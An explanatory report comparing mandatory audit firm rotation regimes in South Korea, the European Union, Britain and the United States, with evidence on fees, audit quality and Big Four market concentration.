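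In October 2026 the FSS notified 1,193 companies that they would have a designated auditor for 2027, according to the news agency report *금감원, 내년 1193개사 감사인 지정 예고* (양, 2026). Of these, 404 were periodic cases and 789 were for cause. Only 92 of the periodic cases were starting a new three-year term. A study that treated all designated audits alike would therefore mix companies designated on schedule with companies designated because of problems.

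Officials sort audit firms into groups A to D by size and ability to pay damages, and have assigned large listed companies only to firms in group A. This differs from the Gujarat study, where researchers drew auditors at random. Audit firms and companies file the information for the Korean assignments every September. Samil PwC's *GAAS* (2025) warns that the authorities can also designate an auditor for a company that does not file.

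A company has two weeks after the first notice to object. After the final notice, which is due on 12 November in 2026, it has a week to ask for a different firm. It can request one from a higher group, a lower group or the same group, but only once and only in the first year. It can also object that the firm is not independent or does not know its industry. The company and the firm must normally sign a contract within two weeks of the final notice.

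The company still pays the auditor, and there is no fixed fee like Gujarat's. The designated firm leaves after three years regardless of its conclusions, and the company then chooses its own auditor again. The firm therefore has little reason to please the managers, unless it hopes to sell the company other services or win the audit in a later period.

### A new auditor and an auditor the client did not choose

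Designation brings in a new firm and takes the choice away from the client at the same time. To separate these effects, researchers need to compare the right audits:

| Audit | Is the firm new to the client? | Did the client choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its auditor | No | Yes |
| Company changes auditor by choice | Yes | Yes |
| First year of designation | Yes | No |
| Third year of designation | No | No |

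Comparing a first designated year with an ordinary continuing audit mixes the effect of changing auditors with the effect of who chose the new one. A comparison with voluntary changes isolates the second effect, except that companies that change auditors voluntarily may be unusual in other ways.

김 and 유 (2022), in *주기적 감사인 지정이 감사보수 및 감사시간에 미치는 영향*, studied companies on South Korea's two main stock markets in 2019 and 2020. Designated auditors worked more hours and charged higher fees than auditors that companies had chosen. The difference remained among companies that had changed auditor in 2020, so newness alone does not explain it. Longer hours suggest more effort but do not prove that the audit was better. A designated firm has reason to be careful because the regulator may punish a failure, and it can also charge for extra work without fear of losing the client.

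Evidence on whether designation improves the quality of accounts is mixed. Mun examined 980 annual accounts from 2019 and 2020 in *Impact of Periodic Auditor Designation on Audit Quality* and found that designation had no significant effect on the quality of accruals. The designated auditors were probably all in their first year with the company, so their inexperience could have offset any gain from greater independence.

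In *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, Kim and Kim found better accounts under periodic designation. They measured earnings smoothing, in which managers move profit between years to make results look steadier than they are, and other measures produced the same result. Earnings smoothing is an imperfect measure because smooth profits can also come from a stable business. A useful further test would compare a designated auditor's third year with that of an auditor the client had chosen, when both would have had time to learn the business.

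### What companies pay and what they get

The average audit fee at listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021, according to figures from the listed companies' association that Lee reports. Over the same period, the share of listed companies with an auditor designated by either route rose from 8.4 to 52 percent. One company's fee rose from 23 million won to 422 million in a year after a designated firm took over.

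Some increase in fees was inevitable. In the earlier example, a firm with only three years to recover its start-up cost must charge about 13.9 a year to break even, nearly 40 percent more than the 10 that an incumbent with no time limit charges. That is well short of the doubling that companies saw. New rules on internal controls and minimum audit hours also added work, as a roundtable speaker pointed out, so designation caused only part of the rise.

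Business groups think compulsory rotation costs more than it is worth. Two federations of smaller companies called it a "Galapagos regulation", meaning one found nowhere else, and the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry asked the regulator in 2023 to abolish it. Companies also complain that audit firms demand too many documents, and one speaker said a designated firm needs one to two years to understand a large company. Supporters answer that companies used to pay so little because auditors could not refuse their requests. If that is right, the old fees are a poor benchmark for judging current ones.

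Both sides have money at stake. Small and medium-sized audit firms were the keenest to keep 6+3, while the Big Four expected little effect from a change. International rankings do not settle the matter either, because they may partly reflect executives' dislike of the rules. IMD, a Swiss business school that relies heavily on executives' opinions, ranked South Korea last of 63 countries for accounting transparency in 2017, 46th in 2020 and 53rd in 2021.

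In 2023 the government considered softening the rule by either letting companies choose their auditor for nine years before a three-year designation, or keeping the six years of free choice and cutting the designation to two years. The table shows the share of time a company's audit firm would be in its first two years with the company, if the company kept one firm throughout each period of free choice.

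| Arrangement | Share of years with a firm in its first two |
|---|---|
| 6 free years, 3 designated | 44% |
| 6 free years, 2 designated | 50% |
| 9 free years, 3 designated | 33% |
| Firm rotation every 10 years | 20% |

Companies opposed a shorter designated period because it would bring new auditors more often. A longer free period needed a change in the law. Asia Business Daily's *Periodic Auditor Appointment System '6+3' Remains Unchanged After Surgery* reports that government-commissioned researchers could not tell which version was best and wanted three to five more years of data. The plan stalled.

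### When the old and new auditors disagree

If a designated firm thinks earlier accounts were wrong, the company may have to correct them, and its previous auditor has to defend having approved them. Suppose the old firm let a company treat 3 billion won of development spending as an asset, and the new firm thinks the project will never make money. Nobody can prove either firm right with a document, but the company and both firms may face an investigation. According to the roundtable, smaller companies often follow the current auditor because they cannot judge the question themselves.

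The authorities expected more of these disputes once designation began, and in January 2020 they announced a mediation panel with an independent chair, which Park describes in *Financial Authorities to Establish Coordination Body for Auditor 'Opinion Discrepancies'*. The audit firms must first try to settle the dispute themselves. The panel hears a case only if one of the firms is a designated auditor and the company requests mediation. Regulators said they would take the mediation into account when deciding any later penalties.

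An official at the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) expected the panel to reduce the number of corrections. That would be good if new auditors were correcting judgments only because they differed from their own. But a panel that encouraged compromise could also leave real errors uncorrected and make the incumbent less afraid of a successor. One speaker said that even the experts disagree, with votes of three to two. The panel does give an auditor some protection if others question the decision years later.

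### Exemptions for well-governed companies

Since May 2025, companies with good oversight of their accounts and audits have been able to postpone designation for three years, which lets them choose their own auditors for nine years. A committee of outside experts scores applicants on 17 criteria, including the independence of the company's internal audit function and how openly it chooses its auditor (Asia Business Daily, *"Auditor Designation Deferral" for Companies with Excellent Accounting and Audit Governance*, 2025).

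The first three companies to qualify were the tobacco company KT&G, KB Financial Group and Hyundai Motor Securities, which all scored at least 800 points. They lose the exemption if, for example, accounting fraud comes to light, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT&G, KB Financial Group, and Hyundai Motor Securities Granted Three-Year Deferral*. KT&G earned marks for the 23 people supporting its audit committee, and Hyundai Motor Securities for support staff who averaged more than 20 years' service.

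The idea is sensible if a strong audit committee can stop managers from choosing a lenient auditor. But staff numbers and experience are easier to score than a committee's willingness to oppose managers, and Lennox's American evidence suggests that members who object may not stay long.

### The 2026 changes and the fall in audit hours

Large listed companies complain that they have few designated firms to choose from, and the regulator wants to increase the number. A draft regulation of July 2026 would let mid-sized firms with top quality scores audit large listed companies if they can cover damages of 1.5 times the standard amount. Large firms would need an oversight committee with a majority of outside members, according to Asia Business Daily's *Mid-Sized Accounting Firms with High Audit Quality*. The February plan behind the draft would also extend designation for cause to more unlisted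 companies, namely those with assets of at least 500 billion won whose largest shareholder has changed three times in three years, or where someone has embezzled money (Asia Business Daily's *Executives Involved in Accounting Fraud to Face Up to 5-Year Ban*).

Regulators are now more worried about audits where companies choose their own auditors. Choi Woon-yeol, head of the accountants' institute, says designation has improved audits but that audit firms undercut each other's fees once it ends. He suggested barring the worst offenders from designated work, according to 메트로신문's *최운열 "감사품질 훼손하는 과당경쟁 막아야"…회계개혁 후속과제 제시* (2026).

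Between 2022 and 2025, the average audit fee at listed companies fell from 264 million to 252 million won, and average hours from 2,458 to 2,348, according to 전, in *이찬진 금감원장 "회계 감리주기 단축 추진…고의 분식회계 무관용 제재"*. Both fell by 4.5 percent, so the average hourly rate stayed at about 107,000 won. The drop in hours could mean weaker audits, but auditors also need fewer hours as they get to know a client, and clients have been asking for lower fees because auditors now use AI, as 전 (2026) notes in *금융위, 공인회계사 인력 수급 안정화 추진…AI 영향·수습난 고려*.

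The FSS plans to inspect companies whose audit hours have dropped sharply and to review all listed companies more often. It currently reviews each one about every 20 years, so a chief executive who serves four years has only about a one-in-five chance of facing a review.

The authorities will begin reviewing periodic designation from scratch in 2027, according to 이데일리's *주기적 지정감사제 원점 재검토 앞두고…금융위, 저가 수임 감리 착수* (30 November 2026). The newspaper cites research that found much higher fees but no confirmed improvement in audit quality. Any legal changes would follow in 2028, by which time every listed company under the rule should have had a designated auditor at least once.

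## What the European Union's 2014 reform changed

The European Commission began to consider a firm rotation rule for the whole Union in 2010, the year South Korea dropped its first one. The resulting Regulation 537/2014 limits audit firms to ten years with a listed company, bank or insurer. It covered about 19,000 companies in 2017, far more than the Italian or Korean rules. But legislators changed several other audit rules at the same time, and many companies changed auditors before they had to, so the effects of rotation are hard to isolate.

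### How legislators arrived at ten years

The Union rejected firm rotation in its 2006 audit directive, which required only partner rotation, because legislators expected that changing firms would do more harm than good to audit quality. The Commission reopened the question after the financial crisis. In a Green Paper, a discussion document published on 13 October 2010, the Commission argued that changing partners within a firm did not make auditors independent enough.

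More than 600 people and organisations replied. *On the Political Decision of Audit Market Regulation* cites a count in which 71 percent of them opposed firm rotation, but a Commission official later told American regulators that investors strongly supported it. Both could be true if most of the replies came from auditors and companies.

In November 2011 the Commission proposed a limit of six years, or nine if two firms audited the company jointly. The European Parliament wanted 14 years and the Council of Ministers, which represents national governments, wanted ten. The institutions reached a preliminary deal in December 2013, and Parliament endorsed it on 3 April 2014, according to *Reform of the EU Statutory Audit Market* (EUbusiness, 2014).

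*On the Political Decision of Audit Market Regulation* concludes that the ten-year limit came from bargaining more than from evidence. None of the earlier research it reviews on audit quality and tenure points to ten years in particular. Quick and Wiemann (2011), for example, found that German audits improved after the first three years and were stable from the seventh. Reguera-Alvarado and colleagues (2019) studied six countries and found the least manipulation of profits at about seven years of tenure, but the result was only weakly significant.

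The same paper covers 1,896 listed non-financial companies from 2008 to 2017. In 2014 the average audit firm had been with its client for 8.7 years. Half of the companies had kept their auditor for about six years or less, but some relationships were much longer. PwC, for example, had audited the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall for 91 years by 2017. In 2014 the auditors of 384 companies, nearly 30 percent, had already served longer than the limit their country later set, so the rule mattered mainly to a minority of companies.

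### Who had to change, and when

The regulation applied from 17 June 2016, but the deadline for replacing a long-serving auditor depended on how long the auditor had served when the regulation entered into force in June 2014.

| Auditor's tenure in June 2014 | When the company had to change |
|---|---|
| 20 years or more | No new or renewed appointment from 17 June 2020 |
| 11 to 19 years | No new or renewed appointment from 17 June 2023 |
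| 10 years or less | When the maximum term ran out |

These dates spread changes of auditor over several years, but in an odd order. A company whose auditor had served nine years by 2014 had to act years before one whose auditor had served 50. An auditor that had served 19 years by 2014 could stay for about 28 in total.

An appointment can extend beyond ten years only if national law allows it, the audit committee recommends it, the board proposes it and shareholders vote for it. Within the first ten years, the company can renew the appointment without inviting other bids. According to guidance from CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, the years before a break of less than four years still count toward the ten-year limit, so a firm that audits a company for six years and leaves for three can return for only four more.

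Governments used the options differently. The Netherlands allows no extension and makes partners leave an audit after five years instead of seven. Spain allows four more years if a second firm joins the audit. National maximums across the Union ranged from five to 24 years and averaged almost 17, so many countries did not apply a ten-year limit.

### The consulting rules that began at the same time

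The regulation also restricts what an auditor can sell to its client besides the audit. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, bans services such as bookkeeping, payroll, internal audit, tax advice and the design of financial control systems. Member states may still allow some tax and valuation work that has no direct or material effect on the accounts.

Once an auditor has sold a company permitted non-audit services for three consecutive years, its fees for them cannot exceed 70 percent of the average audit fee over the last three years. If a company paid 1 million, 1.1 million and 1.2 million euros for its audits, the average is 1.1 million and the cap is 770,000 euros. Because the calculation needs three years of fees, the cap probably had no effect until 2020 on companies whose financial year is the calendar year. After each rotation, the new auditor also has about three years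 without a cap.

Like rotation, these rules address an auditor's dependence on the client for income. Suppose a company changes auditors in 2017, stops buying tax advice from its auditor and publishes more accurate accounts in 2018. The new firm may have noticed the old errors, or it may have felt freer to object because it had no tax work to lose. Researchers cannot tell which explanation is right by comparing accounts from before and after the reform.

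The consulting rules also changed who could become the next auditor. A company that wants its tax adviser to bid for the audit has to find another tax adviser first, and the outgoing auditor is an obvious candidate. If the two firms swap roles, the company's consulting bill stays the same, but its auditor earns much less from consulting.

### Audit quality after a change in the Netherlands

The Netherlands provides some of the earliest evidence because the Dutch parliament acted before the Union did. In 2012 it passed a law that would have limited audit firms to eight years with the same client from January 2014. The government postponed the start to 2016, then dropped the law in autumn 2015 in favour of the EU's ten-year limit. By then many companies had changed audit firms to comply.

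de Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld (2020), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies*, examined the annual reports of 114 Dutch listed companies for 2012 to 2016, of which 74 had changed auditors at least once. They looked for seven signs that an auditor was being strict, including qualified opinions, late accounts, and profit warnings or write-downs. They then compared the old firm's last year, the new firm's first year and the year of the decision with ordinary years.

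Six of the seven signs had no statistical link to rotation. The exception was that companies were less likely to issue a profit warning or write down an asset in the outgoing audit firm's last year, with an estimated chance of about 7 percent, compared with about 17 percent in an ordinary year. We would expect the opposite if auditors became bolder before leaving, as the Chinese partners in Lennox, Wu and Zhang's study seemed to.

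This result is weak evidence, because the sample contained only 48 warnings or write-downs and many of them would have happened whoever the auditor was. Testing seven signs in three kinds of year also makes 21 comparisons, and about one would look significant by chance.

The study is better known for its claim that first-year audits contain more errors, which is based on a survey of regulators, auditors, companies and users of accounts rather than a count of errors. Of the roughly 170 people who answered the question, 57 percent agreed that the risk of deficiencies is higher in a new auditor's first year, and 18 percent disagreed. Auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers agreed less than the other respondents, so the result does not just reflect auditors' opposition to the rule.

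Since 2014 Dutch auditors have had to describe in their reports the matters they found most significant, known as key audit matters. In at least 17 first-year audits, or 23 percent, the new firm acknowledged the risk of a first-year audit by listing the first year itself as a key audit matter. Most of these firms explained how they had learned about the company, checked its opening balances and talked to the previous auditor.

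Seventy percent of respondents also agreed that the reform helped with the familiarity threat, and 61 percent that it strengthened independence, but only 39 percent agreed that it raised audit quality, while 35 percent disagreed. The rule was little more than a year old when they gave these opinions. Two-thirds wanted some limit on tenure, even though many of them were auditors.

Many respondents wanted better handovers, and 99 chose the outgoing firm's audit documentation as something to improve. One respondent warned that an extensively regulated handover conflicts with the idea of a fresh perspective. Shadowing by a new partner has the same drawback.

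Cabal-Garcia and colleagues (2019) found no improvement in financial reporting after any of Spain's audit reforms of 2002, 2010 and 2015, according to *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation*, a paper mainly about fees. The 2015 reform had had little time to work. None of the Dutch or Spanish evidence compares companies that had to change auditors with similar ones that did not, so it cannot show how good the accounts would have been without the reform.

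### Cheaper first audits

Spain had no working rotation rule before the EU's, and its companies publish what they pay their auditors. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* uses 909 yearly accounts of Spanish listed companies from 2011 to 2018, during which 65 companies changed auditors 76 times. Of those changes, 51 came in 2015 to 2018, about twice as many as in the previous four years, but only 13 of the 51 were compulsory.

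In the year a company changed auditors, average audit fees fell by about 20 percent for changes before 2015, from 1.22 million to 0.98 million euros, and by about 15 percent for later changes, from 4.6 million to 3.9 million. Fees then rose by around 10 percent in the second year. Audit firms were therefore already charging low first-year fees to win clients before the reform, and the average percentage discount did not grow after it.

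After allowing for companies' size, debts and other features, the paper also found that first-year fees from 2015 to 2018 were about 45 percent lower than usual after compulsory changes and about 27 percent lower after voluntary ones. The paper treats the difference between these discounts as real, but its regression included only 12 compulsory changes, and a rough calculation suggests the difference could be due to chance.

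The paper's evidence on later years is less consistent. Fees stayed about a quarter below normal in the second and third years in the regression covering 2015 to 2018, but were above normal in the one starting in 2011. DeAngelo's model predicts that firms recover the first-year loss later, but the Spanish data cover too few years to show whether they do.

Dutch companies had a similar experience, but the discount went mostly to the biggest. At the 25 largest companies on the Amsterdam exchange, which make up the AEX index, audit fees fell by an average of 9.4 percent in the new firm's first year. At other companies they rose by an average of 16.3 percent, though the median rise was under 1 percent, so a few large increases account for most of the average. De Jong and colleagues suggest that audit firms accept less money for a prestigious client, and worry that the firms will spend fewer hours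 on the audits that need the most. One company told its shareholders that it had used the change to cut the audit of its subsidiaries to the legal minimum.

Non-audit fees changed more sharply in Spain. At companies that changed auditors between 2015 and 2018, the average non-audit fee paid to the auditor fell by 64 percent in the year of the change, from 749,000 to 271,000 euros. Before the reform it had barely changed. A few large groups dominate these averages, and the data cover only payments to the main auditor, so some of the work may have gone to the previous auditor. The average auditor in Spain already earned far less from non-audit work than the cap allows, so the ban and companies' caution are more likely causes of the fall than the cap.

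Later figures for the whole Union show little sign of a lasting rise in audit fees relative to company revenue. Forvis Mazars' *Audit fees benchmark and market structure of listed public interest entities* (2024) reports that fees rose by 30 percent, but that in the 12 member states with enough sizeable listed companies they stayed at 0.048 percent of revenue over ten years. At that rate, a company with revenue of 1 billion euros pays 480,000 euros for its audit. Forvis Mazars competes with the Big Four for this work, so it is not a neutral source.

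In the earlier example, a ten-year limit raised the yearly fee by about an eighth. The ratio of fees to revenue shows no such increase, although fees might have fallen without the reform. In Spain, for instance, the average fee per audit hour fell from 70.81 euros in 2011 to 65.42 in 2017.

### Why the Big Four kept the market

Legislators also hoped that rotation would give smaller firms a chance by making companies look for new auditors. The regulation cancels contract clauses that restrict a company's choice to certain firms, because some lenders had insisted that borrowers hire a Big Four auditor.

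In practice, rotation may favour the largest firms. For example, only the Big Four might have the staff to audit a bank with subsidiaries in 30 countries. When the bank has to replace one of them as its auditor, a second may be designing its financial control systems and a third running its payroll. Neither can become the auditor unless it stops this work before the first year it would audit. If both keep their contracts, the bank has one candidate left, which knows it has no competitor.

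According to a European Commission study cited by ECMI, a capital markets research institute, some companies that need a new auditor have little or no choice and can become "audit orphans", which no firm is willing to audit.

Frequent changes can also hurt a smaller firm that already has large clients. Suppose the Big Four audit 90 of 100 companies and smaller firms audit ten. If every company changes auditor once in ten years and smaller firms win one contract in 20, they will audit five companies after a decade. If they win one in five, they will audit 20. Rotation moves each firm's market share towards the share of contracts it can win, and firms need money for bids, specialists and offices abroad to win them.

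Some smaller firms have withdrawn from parts of the audit market. In 2018 Grant Thornton announced that it would stop competing for the audits of the biggest British companies, and de Jong and colleagues report that several firms left the Dutch market for listed companies, banks and insurers. In the Dutch survey, 34 percent of respondents agreed that the reform gave smaller firms better access and 45 percent disagreed. One respondent said that companies now invite smaller firms to bid more often but usually still choose one of the Big Four.

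The Commission has to monitor the audit market. According to the trade magazine The Accountant, its first report found that the Big Four had more than 80 percent of the market by turnover in 15 of 21 member states. The report also found too little evidence to judge how well firms competed. ECMI cites a later figure for the Big Four of over 86 percent of EU revenue from auditing listed companies, banks and insurers. Forvis Mazars puts their share of listed companies' audit fees in 2022 at more than 87 percent, excluding Germany. These figures cover different companies and countries, so they do not show a trend.

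A high share after the reform also does not show that the reform failed, because the share might have grown even more without it. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* addresses this with three comparisons. EU companies without public shareholders and American companies did not have to rotate, and Italy changed little in 2016 because it had required rotation since 1975.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Big Four's share falls from 88 to 86 percent among companies that must rotate auditors and from 60 to 58 percent among those that need not. The reform has then probably had no effect on that share, because it fell equally in both groups. The paper estimates that the reduction legislators wanted was "limited or absent". It does not find that concentration rose, so the possibility that a bank will have only one candidate is more a risk for individual companies than a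 proven effect on the market.

None of the comparison groups is perfect. Companies without public shareholders are mostly smaller and have more audit firms to choose from, and American audit rules differ in many other ways. Agreement among the three comparisons is still better evidence than a single before-and-after figure.

Most of these figures also end too early to show the full effect. The European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024) covers 2019 to 2021, but companies whose auditors had served 11 to 19 years in 2014 did not reach their deadline until June 2023.

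### Wirecard and Germany's extensions

Member states can tighten the rule as well as loosen it, and the Wirecard scandal prompted Germany to tighten it. Wirecard, a payments company, was one of the country's largest listed companies when it collapsed in June 2020. EY, its auditor for about ten years, had refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm that 1.9 billion euros existed. As at Parmalat, the missing money was supposed to be in accounts abroad, and someone had supplied forged confirmations.

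Germany had adopted both EU extensions for companies other than banks and insurers. After the collapse, finance minister Olaf Scholz called for shorter terms and a clearer separation between auditing and consulting, as *On the Political Decision of Audit Market Regulation* describes. In 2021 Parliament passed the Financial Market Integrity Strengthening Act. It abolished the extensions, making ten years the maximum for everyone, and cut the limit for partners from seven years to five. It also raised the damages auditors may have to pay.

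Wirecard is a weak argument for the ten-year limit. EY had audited the company for about ten years when the fraud came to light, so a strict limit would have brought in a new firm only around then. The six-year limit the Commission first proposed would have forced a change in the mid-2010s, but the new auditor could have believed the same forged documents.

Wirecard's supervisory board hired another firm, KPMG, for a special investigation after newspapers reported irregularities. In April 2020, before the company collapsed, KPMG reported that it could not verify a large part of Wirecard's revenue. Like the firms that took over Arthur Andersen's clients, KPMG had been warned of possible problems, whereas a firm taking over through scheduled rotation usually would not be.

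### Where the rules stand in the EU and Britain

The Union has kept the ten-year limit and the national options. The regulation requires the Commission to report on how it has worked by 17 June 2028, when several years of data from after the last transition date should be available. Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, describes a significant fall in the numbers of auditors and audit firms over the period, along with persistent concentration. Fewer firms would make rotation harder for companies that already have few candidates, whatever caused the fall.

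When Britain left the Union, *The Statutory Auditors and Third Country Auditors (Amendment) (EU Exit) Regulations 2018* (2018), a draft that the government enacted in 2019, removed the paragraphs of Article 17 that let member states choose shorter or longer terms. The Companies Act 2006 still allows an extension after a tender, so an auditor of a large British company can serve twice as long as one in Germany or the Netherlands, although all three countries started from the same ten-year rule.

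## Why the United States rejected firm rotation

American legislators and regulators have debated compulsory firm rotation on and off since the 1970s and have always chosen milder measures. In 1976 the staff of a Senate subcommittee chaired by Lee Metcalf criticised the largest audit firms as too close to their clients, and suggested making companies change auditors after a set number of years. The Cohen Commission rejected the idea soon afterwards because it thought that changing firms would be expensive and would waste what an auditor learns over a long relationship. It also thought that changing the people on the audit could bring much of the same benefit.

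The idea of mandatory firm rotation returned after Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed. Some witnesses told the Senate that auditors could not stay objective without it, while others said it would disrupt companies and might cost more than it was worth. Congress chose partner rotation instead. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the lead partner and the reviewing partner to leave an audit after five years. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) attributes this outcome to heavy lobbying by the accounting industry, while GAO attributes it to the mixed views Congress heard.

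The act also created the PCAOB, made audit committees responsible for hiring auditors and banned auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit. It required auditors to give an opinion on a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep errors out of its accounts. It told GAO to study mandatory firm rotation.

### Whom GAO asked

GAO published the study in November 2003. It surveyed every audit firm with at least ten listed clients and a random sample of the listed companies in the Fortune 1000, a ranking of the largest American companies. It sent one questionnaire to each company's chief financial officer and another to the chair of its audit committee.

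| Group | Asked | Replied | Thought costs would probably exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger audit firms | 97 | 74 (76%) | 85% |
| Chief financial officers | 330 | 201 (61%) | 92% |
| Audit committee chairs | 330 | 191 (58%) | 89% |

GAO also wrote to smaller audit firms, smaller companies and foreign companies. Only 16 to 30 percent of them replied, so GAO did not treat their answers as typical.

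The average large company had kept its auditor for 22 years. About one in ten had used the same firm for more than 50 years, and the average among these was more than 75 years. About 99 percent had no policy of rotating firms. Roughly four in five of the audit firms and companies thought the risk of a failed audit was higher in a new auditor's early years.

### The estimate of first-year costs

GAO estimated that a company's audit-related costs would be 43 to 128 percent higher in the first year after a compulsory change. It combined the most common answers to four questions. If a normal year's audit costs 100, the calculation runs as follows:

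- The first audit costs 21 to 39 percent more, so the bill is 121 to 139.
- The audit firm's extra marketing adds 6 to 11 percent of that bill.
- Choosing a new auditor costs the company 1 to 14 percent of it.
- Helping the new auditor learn the business costs the company another 11 to 39 percent.

The low estimate is therefore 121 × 1.18, or about 143, and the high estimate is 139 × 1.64, or about 228. A weighted average of all the answers gave an increase of 102 percent. GAO called this an illustration and warned that it was not representative.

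The figures seem alarming partly because they describe a single year. Spread over a ten-year term, the increase would be about 4 to 13 percent a year. GAO also found that audit fees at some large companies averaged 0.04 percent of operating expenses. At that rate, a company with expenses of 10 billion dollars would pay 4 million for its audit, and changing auditors would cost it an extra 1.7 to 5.1 million once a decade.

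The survey was less reliable about who would pay. About 87 percent of the audit firms said they would probably pass the extra first-year cost on to clients under a rotation rule, and 97 percent of the companies expected them to. When Spanish companies later had to change firms under the EU rule, the new firms charged them less than usual in the first year. The firms may have recovered the discount later, but the survey responses did not reflect how hard they would compete for new clients.

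### What the survey can establish

The people GAO surveyed knew what audits cost and how long a new auditor takes to get to know a client, so their answers about both are useful, even though they had reason to exaggerate. But they were poor judges of whether long relationships make auditors too lenient. An auditor who has grown too comfortable with a client is unlikely to know it, and the finance chiefs were among the managers whose influence over auditors was in question. GAO also relied on the finance chiefs to pass the second questionnaire on to their audit committees.

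GAO interviewed some institutional investors, regulators and consumer advocates, but it did not survey a sample of investors, who have the most to gain from a strict audit. Most of those interviewed also opposed a rule for the time being, although supporters included a consumer group and two people involved in overseeing accountants.

Answers that went against the respondents' interests deserve more weight. The wish to keep a client is a moderate or stronger factor in how a partner deals with serious accounting problems, according to 28 percent of the audit firms and 33 percent of the companies. Only about 18 percent of each group thought it would still be one under firm rotation. So a sizeable minority of those who would pay for the rule accepted its main premise, and many of them expected it to help.

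GAO also asked about alternatives, including a multiyear contract that only the auditor could end. Bazerman and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2002. Among the companies, 61 percent saw no benefit in it and 5 percent saw a large benefit, compared with 22 percent of the audit firms that saw a large benefit. Companies may have been right that they need to be able to dismiss a bad auditor, but that power also makes an auditor afraid to object.

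### Early evidence from Andersen's clients

As well as collecting opinions, GAO compared restatements at companies that had changed auditors with those at companies that had not. More than 1,200 listed companies had moved from Arthur Andersen to the other larger firms, which GAO described as a partial form of mandatory rotation. Of the 204 large companies that changed auditors in 2002, eight (3.9 percent) restated their accounts because of errors or fraud, compared with nine (1.2 percent) of the 756 that kept their auditors.

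A rough calculation suggests that a gap this large would seldom arise by chance. New auditors may have found errors the old ones had missed, but Andersen's clients might also have had worse accounts to begin with. In most cases GAO could not tell from the public filings whether the old auditor, the new one or the company had found the error. Singer and Zhang's later work on the same collapse measured how long misstatements lasted, and it supports the first explanation somewhat better than GAO's count could.

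GAO concluded that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to improve audits. It was fairly certain about the extra costs and much less certain about the benefits. It advised waiting for several years of experience with the new law before deciding, and did not find that rotation fails. In the meantime, audit committees could change firms on their own initiative if an auditor had served for more than ten years or earned large consulting fees.

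### The PCAOB reopens the question

By 2011 the PCAOB had inspected auditors for eight years and found hundreds of what it calls audit failures, meaning audits with too little work to support the opinion. The Accountant reported that Chairman James Doty complained of a "disturbing lack of scepticism" among auditors. On 16 August the board published a concept release, which a regulator uses to gather comments before deciding whether to propose a rule. Among other things, the board asked whether a limit should apply only to tenures of more than ten years, or only to the audits of the largest companies (PCAOB, 2011).

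In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, Doty (2011) started from the fact that the client pays the auditor and argued that a term limit might reduce the pressure to protect a long relationship at investors' expense. He cited an audit firm's offer to be a partner in helping a potential client "achieve its goals" as a sign of the wrong attitude. Inspectors read working papers and cannot see what auditors were thinking, so he did not accept the lack of a proven link between a failure and a biased auditor as proof that no bias existed.

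Jay Hanson, a board member, replied the same day in *Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* (2011) that nobody yet knew why the audits had failed. Auditors might have lacked technical skill, run out of time before a filing deadline or cut their work because of low fees. Inspectors deliberately choose risky audits, so their findings do not show how common a problem is. They had found only one firm making sales pitches like the one Doty quoted. Hanson also pointed out that several new auditing standards had not yet affected the audits the board had inspected.

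Rotation could reduce audit failures caused by reluctance to object but increase those caused by lack of knowledge, so its net effect depends on how common each cause is. Suppose rotation halves the first kind and increases the second by a quarter. If 30 of 100 failures come from reluctance and the rest from lack of knowledge, rotation prevents 15 and adds 17.5. If 50 come from reluctance, it prevents 25 and adds 12.5. Under these hypothetical assumptions, rotation reduces total failures only if reluctance causes more than a third of them, and the PCAOB did not know the actual share.

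More than 600 people and organisations sent comments to the PCAOB, and the great majority opposed rotation. Their number is weak evidence that the case against rotation was strong, since many writers had the same interests and gave the same reasons. *Audit Firm Perspective on Audit Firm Rotation and Enhancing Independence* examines the letters of 15 American audit firms and finds that they opposed rotation for similar reasons. The PCAOB held public meetings and reopened the comment period in June 2012 (Journal of Accountancy, *PCAOB invites additional comments on audit firm rotation*, 2012), but it never proposed a rule.

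### How the arguments stood up

Opponents said there was no evidence that long tenure causes audit failures. One company's in-house lawyer, quoted in *More on "The PCAOB's New Concept Release on Auditor Rotation & Independence"* (2011), was surprised that the release more or less admitted this. Most studies available in 2011 did find worse audits in the first years after a company changed auditors, but they covered voluntary changes, so they were weaker evidence against a mandatory rule than opponents claimed. Doty's supporters also had little evidence because, as he pointed out, inspectors cannot read minds.

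Opponents also warned about the learning curve for new auditors. Doty answered that more than 6,500 companies, nearly 52 percent of those listed, had voluntarily changed auditors between 2003 and 2006. That is about 13 percent a year, while a ten-year limit would force about 10 percent of companies to change each year. So the audit market could evidently handle that many changes. It is less clear that it could handle as many among multinationals, because the companies that changed were probably smaller on average than those that had kept one firm for decades.

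A third objection was that audit committees are better placed than a regulator to decide when to change auditors. The Clearing House's *TCH Opposes Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation* (2011), a bank association's summary of its comment letter, lists this reason first. According to Hamilton (2011), Denny Beresford, who wrote to the board from the perspective of an audit committee member, also thought the proposal overlooked the committee's role. A committee can consider circumstances that a fixed limit doesn't allow for, such as a merger that makes it a bad year to change auditors.

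However, committees had seldom used this freedom to rotate firms regularly. Treasury & Risk reported that perhaps one or two of the 500 largest companies did so eight years after GAO encouraged committees to consider it. Committees may have looked carefully and decided each time that their auditor was still the best choice, but outsiders cannot tell whether a committee that never changes auditors is satisfied or merely passive.

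The most convincing objection was that companies had too few audit firms to choose from. In GAO's survey, 92 percent of audit committee chairs said their company used a Big Four firm, and 94 percent of those would not realistically consider a firm outside the Big Four. In some specialised industries only two firms had the necessary expertise, so a forced change could leave a company with one candidate, or with none if that firm was already its consultant. The PCAOB suggested it might limit the rule to the largest companies, but these had the fewest alternatives.

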